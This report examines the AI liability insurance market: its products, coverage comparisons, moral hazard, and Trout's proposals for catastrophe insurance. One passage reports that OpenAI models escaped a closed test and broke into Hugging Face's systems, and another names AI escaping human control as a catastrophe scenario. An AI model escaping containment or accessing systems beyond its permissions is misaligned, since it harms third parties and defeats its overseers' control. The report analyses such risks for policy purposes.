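According to CSIS, Yoshua Bengio has proposed that governments require AI companies to carry liability insurance modeled on the nuclear industry's. (Bengio is an investor in Armilla, which could benefit from such a requirement.) LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, along with wider punitive damages for catastrophes that insurers can't cover. Mandatory insurance would increase demand, but it wouldn't make customers' losses independent of one another or create the capital to pay them.

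A government backstop could make a large shared failure more expensive unless insurers and AI developers had to bear a substantial part of the cost first. If insurers expect the government to cover the worst losses, they have less reason to limit how many customers depend on one model. CSIS argues that a backstop would cost nothing if Abraham and Sharkey are right that private insurers can cope, because it would never pay out, but this accounts only for direct payments.

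## How rival AI policies differ, and whether insurance makes AI safer

A business buying AI insurance in late 2026 can choose a standalone liability policy like Armilla's, a guarantee of a model's performance, or an endorsement that adds AI cover to an existing policy. The table compares the main products, using details from CSIS, Leung and colleagues, and Insurance Journal.

| Seller | Main customers | How the cover works | Launched |
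|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Firms that build or use AI | Pays outsiders' claims, in some cases after a listed system misses a performance measure | April 2025 |
| AIUC | Companies that sell AI agents | Liability cover for agents that pass an audit against AIUC's own standard | July 2025 |
| Testudo | Mid-sized and large businesses that use generative AI | Pays for lawsuits brought during the policy period | January 2026 |
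| Munich Re (aiSure) | Vendors that guarantee a model's performance | Pays when the model misses an agreed target | 2018 |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | Small businesses | AI liability cover | March 2026 |
| Cowbell | Smaller US businesses that use AI agents | Pays the business's own losses and outsiders' claims after an "AI Incident" | January 2027 |
| Coalition | Its cyber and tech E&O customers | Endorsements to those policies | December 2026 (latest version) |
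| AXA XL | Companies with their own generative AI models | Endorsement to its cyber policy | October 2024 |
| CFC | Buyers of its existing policies | AI wording inside seven product lines | June 2026 |

Published limits are still small. Armilla offers up to $25 million in total. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) claimed at its July 2025 launch to cover up to $50 million in losses, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. CSIS gave the same figure for AIUC in 2026 and puts the highest limits in the specialty market at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Cowbell's announcement did not include a limit.

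### AIUC and its audit standard

AIUC insures AI agents that meet AIUC-1, a standard it developed with input from Stanford, MIT and others. Stan (2026), in *Lovable's answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd's*, reports that the standard has 51 requirements under six principles. They cover, for example, how an agent handles passwords, when a person must supervise it, and whether it runs in a closed environment where its mistakes can't spread. For each requirement, a company needs a written policy, a technical control and a working process. Every quarter, outside testers also try to make the agent fail.

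Armilla also includes a certification with each policy, but its own staff assess the AI. AIUC uses outside testers, which partly addresses the objection that a firm selling insurance shouldn't also assess the customer's AI. But AIUC wrote the standard, and it gains when certified companies buy cover. According to Fortune (2025), its investors include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, so one of its owners also has a stake in a company whose models power many agents.

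It is less clear whether a customer can claim directly from the insurer or must first claim against the vendor. Stan writes that customers who use a certified agent are insured, through Lloyd's, against the failures the standard is meant to prevent, but Coverager describes cover for the AI companies, so that they can protect their customers.

### Guarantees, lawsuits and an example

Munich Re's aiSure backs a performance guarantee that an AI vendor gives its customers. The vendor and Munich Re agree on a target, such as an accuracy rate, and the policy pays if the model falls below it. The premium rises with the amount guaranteed, and each guarantee has its own limit. Munich Re also receives regular performance reports, which could help it notice early if many customers' models are getting worse at the same time.

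Testudo compiles data on generative AI lawsuits, and its policy applies when someone sues. Armilla's tests are better at showing how often a chatbot gives wrong answers, but Testudo's data should be more useful for estimating how often those answers lead to lawsuits.

Suppose a software company sells an agent that approves invoices. The agent's accuracy drops from 97 to 90 percent, and one client overpays its suppliers by $300,000. If the software company had guaranteed 95 percent accuracy, backed by aiSure, the client could collect what the company had promised without proving negligence. If the software company had Coalition's endorsement instead, the client would first have to make a claim against the company. Coalition illustrates its cover with a very similar case, a negligence suit over an AI product that deteriorates.

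The client might also have its own insurance. Testudo's policy would probably pay the client nothing, because nobody has sued it. Cowbell's policy covers some of a business's losses from an AI agent's unapproved actions or failed controls, so it might reimburse part of the $300,000 directly. The client would still have to show that the overpayments fit the policy's terms.

### Cover added to existing policies

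Coalition argues against buying AI liability insurance separately. Michael Phillips, who leads its cyber underwriting, said cyber and tech E&O policies should evolve to cover AI explicitly, according to Insurance Journal. This would avoid some of the disputes between insurers described earlier. But cover added by endorsement usually shares the limit of the policy it amends. If a ransomware attack uses up $4 million of a company's $5 million policy, only $1 million remains for a claim about its chatbot.

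Coalition's December 2026 endorsements also cover AI-generated content that defames a competitor or infringes its rights, and "LLMjacking", in which attackers take over a company's AI account and run up charges. Larger companies can buy cover for investigations, settlements and insurable penalties under AI regulations. Smaller ones can buy a narrower endorsement for penalties over disclosure failures, such as not telling customers they are talking to a chatbot. The regulatory part of Armilla's policy may not cover such failures.

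AXA XL's endorsement covers data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU AI Act. It applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so a shop that uses a chatbot supplied by OpenAI would not be covered. Armilla, Testudo and Cowbell all offer cover to companies that use AI, so CSIS's claim that most of the specialty market leaves out such businesses seems too broad.

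According to *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026), CFC has extended its AI wording to its intellectual property policy. That could suit a vendor whose customers demand copyright cover, since Armilla doesn't name copyright among its six kinds of loss.

### Newer entrants

Cowbell's policy, on sale from 1 January 2027, is the closest new rival to Armilla's. Its liability cover may include claims for copyright infringement, algorithmic discrimination and bodily injury. Armilla's public descriptions don't make clear whether its policy covers any of these. Cowbell's policy may also pay to correct bad output and investigate an incident, costs that liability policies normally don't cover. A small company would still need to know Cowbell's limits and exclusions to tell which policy offers more.

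Harbor, a San Francisco company with $10 million in initial funding, combines insurance with constant monitoring. It lists a customer's AI agents, measures each one's risk, and measures it again whenever the agent's model, tools or data change. Its software also checks each decision against the customer's rules and blocks those that break them, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026). If this works, it would address the problem of a chatbot changing so much between January and March that a January test no longer describes it. The launch report gives no results or policy limit and does not name an insurer.

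Another startup, Klaimee, also scores agents before offering liability cover. Klaimee says its cover applies when an agent acts on its own, according to Coverager's *Klaimee raises $5.5 million*. That condition could exclude losses from an employee following a chatbot's bad advice, because a person made the final decision.

### What Leung and colleagues counted

The most systematic comparison of these products is the study by Leung and colleagues, which uses public evidence up to May 2026. They listed 55 threats, including hallucinations, deepfake fraud and stolen data, and compared each with 26 insurance items: 14 products or endorsements that cover AI, six traditional types of policy, and six exclusions or expected exclusions.

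Three people separately judged each of the 1,430 combinations. They used AI models to find sources and check consistency, but made the decisions themselves. When they disagreed, they discussed the evidence, and if they still couldn't agree, they chose the more cautious answer. They found no relevant public position in 969 cases. Of the other 461, they classed 243 as covered, 127 as unclear and 91 as excluded.

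| Product | Threats classed as covered, out of 55 | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| AIUC | 44 | 80% |
| Coalition's AI cyber endorsement | 41 | 75% |
| Armilla's liability policy | 30 | 55% |
| Testudo | 22 | 40% |
| Munich Re aiSure | 12 | 22% |

A higher count doesn't mean a better policy. The coders treated a threat as covered if a seller's public material named it or used a term broad enough to include it, so a general promise to cover "AI agent failure" could count toward many threats. Munich Re scores low partly because it describes a specific arrangement, in which payment depends on an agreed target. A buyer might prefer that to a longer list of threats with no clear trigger for payment.

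The totals also depend on how the list divides threats. It separates prompt injection from indirect prompt injection, for example, although the two almost always occur together for insurance purposes. The counts leave out coverage limits, so a policy that paid at most $25,000 for a hallucination could get the same credit as one that paid up to $5 million.

Claims data would be a much better test. An insurer can publish a loss development triangle, a table showing how the cost of each year's claims grows as cases settle. Leung and colleagues found no such table for any AI product they studied. Armilla and AIUC had been selling cover for less than two years, and Munich Re does not publish separate losses for aiSure despite its longer history. Outsiders therefore cannot compare how often these companies pay or refuse claims.

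The risks insurers advertise cover for also differ from those that most often cause incidents. In the companion study of public AI incidents, deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, but only three products advertised cover for it. Seven advertised cover for drift, which caused none of the recorded incidents but may be easier to define in a contract. Many victims of deepfake fraud would also seek cover under a crime policy, so the comparison doesn't prove that insurers have chosen the wrong risks.

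### Why businesses buy

Customers' contracts are probably the strongest reason to buy AI insurance now. Large companies often refuse to work with a supplier without proof of the right cover, and Armilla's Phil Dawson has described a Fortune 100 contract with detailed AI insurance requirements. Stan sees the same motive at Lovable, whose coding agent lets people without technical training build software. In August 2026, Lovable became the first coding platform to earn AIUC-1 certification, which may help corporate purchasing departments approve it. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs also has an AIUC policy.

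The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in China, France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. CSIS reports that more than 90 percent saw a need for AI cover. Over two-thirds said they would accept a premium increase of 10 percent or more for policies that also covered generative AI.

It is much easier to say that a company needs insurance than to pay for it. For a retailer that spends $60,000 a year on its existing policies, 10 percent more is $6,000, less than a quarter of the $26,600 premium in the earlier pricing example. The survey also asked about extensions to existing policies, so its result supports Coalition's approach at least as much as Armilla's.

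No seller of standalone AI policies appears to have published the number sold or the premiums collected, so it is unclear how much of this interest has led to purchases. The closest figure in CSIS's paper is for technology insurance in China, where premiums reportedly grew about 44 percent in 2025, but that category includes much more than AI, and state policy encourages it. AIUC raised $15 million at launch, but that shows only that investors expect a market.

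The effect of insurance on safety depends partly on why vendors buy it. A vendor that needs a certificate to win a contract has an incentive to find the cheapest policy its customer will accept. If the customer asks only for "AI liability insurance", the vendor benefits from an easy assessment, whereas a customer that asks for AIUC-1 or an equally demanding audit forces the vendor to improve its product or lose the sale.

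### How an insurer can reduce harm

An insurer that will pay for an AI failure has a financial reason to prevent it. Harbor makes this argument for its own product, and the argument has a long history in other industries. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes still shape American building rules. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959, whose crash-test ratings have influenced how manufacturers design cars.

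Trout (2026) writes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers can require a safety standard before they sell a policy, charge careful customers less, monitor customers' behavior and refuse claims when a customer has broken the contract. AIUC openly requires a safety standard. According to CSIS, underwriters at the insurer Beazley also require customers to answer structured questions about AI governance to get cover.

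Refusing to insure a bad risk has an effect only if the business can't easily operate without cover. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for ships carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports fell sharply because nearly all major oil ports require tankers to be insured. But a shop can run a chatbot without insurance, so if Armilla refuses to cover it, the shop can fix the chatbot, find another insurer or carry on uninsured.

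Trout also says insurers helped cut American road deaths per mile by 90 percent over the 20th century, and workplace injury rates by 50 percent between 1926 and 1945. Technology, laws and working practices also changed during those periods, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from insurers, but they are some evidence that insurers can improve safety.

### Trout's conditions

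Insurance can also make people less careful, a problem called moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) judges insurance by whether insurers' safety work more than makes up for this loss of care. That depends on whether businesses had too little reason to be careful before they bought insurance, and whether insurers can do something about it.

Suppose a company's AI agent has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $5 million loss to outsiders. Having a person approve large payments would cost $40,000 a year and halve that chance. If the company is uninsured and has enough money to pay the loss, human approval saves it an average of $50,000 a year (1 percent of $5 million), so it is worth the cost.

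If the company has a $5 million policy with a $100,000 deductible, the check saves it only $1,000 a year, because its insurers would pay the other $4.9 million of a loss. Without some further incentive, the company has good reason to drop the check. The insurers save $49,000 a year if the company keeps the check, so they could cut the premium by $45,000 in return. Both sides would then be better off, as long as the insurers can confirm that someone really approves the payments.

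In that case, insurance only fixes the problem it created. But it can make the agent safer than it was without insurance if the company has just $1 million. Without insurance, the company can lose at most $1 million, so the check saves it only $10,000 a year. It won't spend $40,000 on the check, even though outsiders would benefit. Legal scholars call such a company "judgment-proof" because it can't pay everything a court might order. Once the company has the $5 million policy, the check saves its insurers $49,000, which gives them a reason to insist on it.

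But this company might never buy the policy. Going uninsured costs it about $20,000 a year on average, while even a bare premium with the check in place would be $49,000. It would buy only if a customer's contract or a law required it to. So the demand described above could improve safety among startups with little money, even though purchasing departments drive it.

In Trout's framework, whether insurers do this work also depends on the kind of risk, the kind of insurer and the number of competitors. In his article on AI governance, Trout also wants insurers to test and monitor AI continuously, require a strong minimum standard and share incident data. He wants governments to make liability clearer and require more transparency from AI companies.

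Trout now works at AIUC, which would benefit if governments and customers accepted this argument. He finished the research before joining and says that AIUC did not pay for it. In the paper, he thanks an AIUC co-founder and the law professor Daniel Schwarcz, one of the most prominent skeptics, for comments.

The framework supports policies like Armilla's less than its connection with an AI insurer might suggest. Trout finds much less potential for insurance to reduce small risks and product accidents, in which a company's product harms its own customers. Those customers can complain or go elsewhere, so the company already has a reason to fix the product. A shop whose chatbot keeps inventing refunds will lose money and goodwill whether or not it has insurance.

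He sees more potential in catastrophes that harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it shows how little influence an outsider can have over a company whose AI causes harm. According to CSIS, Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI that it could use to demand better precautions.

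### Competition and the record of cyber insurance

Competition for customers can weaken insurers' standards. A company that fails AIUC-1 can look for a policy with an easier assessment. An insurer that skips expensive tests can charge less, and several years may pass before claims reveal the mistake. George Lewin-Smith of Testudo told S&P Global that his company was keen to be in the market early. There is no sign that Testudo has relaxed its standards as a result, but every new insurer has to attract customers before it can influence their behavior.

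Cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover more than on security, according to a 2025 study by Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that CSIS summarizes. They set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance the criminals whose attacks they insured against.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual questionnaire, and insurers now agree on some basic controls, such as a second proof of identity at login. He also notes that cyber insurance is profitable, which suggests insurers can price the total risk reasonably well even when they misjudge individual customers. If premiums rise as a company uses more AI, the company has some reason to limit risky uses.

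However, insurers can profit while attacks continue to rise, as long as premiums exceed costs. The improvements Trout describes also came after years of losses. AI insurers could start with better tools, as Armilla and AIUC have, but the history of cyber insurance gives little reason to expect good standards to prevail without outside pressure.

A liability insurer also wants to reduce what it pays out, which doesn't always reduce harm. Trout acknowledges that some cyber insurers supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Similarly, if a notice saying "answers may be wrong" defeats most lawsuits over a chatbot, it may save an AI insurer more per dollar spent than fixing the chatbot, even though people continue to lose money.

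Trout proposes requiring companies to disclose incidents and holding them liable for catastrophes without proof of negligence. A warning label or a clever lawyer would then protect the insurer less. But Mark Geistfeld's argument about strict liability implies that such a rule could make insurance more expensive or harder to find.

CSIS instead concludes from the same record that governments should license independent verifiers, so that an insurer doesn't have to rely on the customer's answers or on its own sales staff. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 for a pilot with up to five verifiers, starting in July 2027. Participation is voluntary, but a company that passes can use the verification as evidence in court. A bill in Ohio would also ban verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. The nonprofit Fathom developed the idea and sponsored CSIS's research, so the recommendation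 isn't entirely disinterested.

Independent verifiers could still compete by being lenient, as auditors sometimes do. This risk would depend largely on whether the state revoked the licenses of verifiers that approved unsafe systems.

### Limits far below a catastrophe

Even an insurer with excellent tests has little reason to prevent losses it won't have to pay. The NotPetya cyberattack cost about $10 billion worldwide, according to Trout. A $25 million policy would cover 0.25 percent of a loss that size, and a $50 million policy 0.5 percent.

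Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a $10 billion AI disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $10 million of harm a year on average, so it is well worth the money. But an insurer with a $50 million limit would save only $50,000 a year on average, so it wouldn't pay for the safeguard or offer a large discount for it. The limit would have to reach $1 billion before the insurer's savings matched the cost.

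Low coverage limits reduce moral hazard, because the company still bears most of a very large loss. But a startup can't pay $10 billion, and its owners may treat all losses large enough to bankrupt it as equivalent. Neither the company nor its insurer therefore has enough reason to guard against such losses.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the AIUC-led report, estimates that limits could reach the billions by 2030, but only if the industry cooperates on incident data, standards, pricing and monitoring. Insurance Business reported that its co-authors included researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. They warn that agents' abilities seem to be growing faster than their reliability, which would make serious incidents more costly. For the worst cases, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping to make biological weapons, they propose separate arrangements instead of ordinary policies.

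Trout's proposal addresses these cases by requiring a few leading AI developers to carry insurance for catastrophes that ordinary policies usually exclude. A single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers, would provide it. With no rival offering easier terms, the insurer could insist on strict safeguards. Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement with a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive isn't independent enough to challenge its owner. In his later article, he suggests letting the industry try to form a mutual voluntarily before imposing a mandate.

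Nuclear power is his main precedent. Nuclear insurers inspect plants and rate their safety. They also estimated that there would be about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. Like AI insurers now, they had very little data. But a reactor's design changes slowly and an inspector can visit it, whereas an AI developer may release several models in a year, each able to do things its predecessor couldn't.

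Also, if a monopoly insurer misjudged a danger, no competitor could profit by correcting the mistake. Trout argues that a mutual would be independent because no single developer could control its board. But the developers together could, and they might all prefer lower premiums and lighter inspections. They would have to weigh that against paying for one another's disasters.

The insurer would also need far more money than the market has supplied so far. Even OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover would pay only 3 percent of a $10 billion loss.
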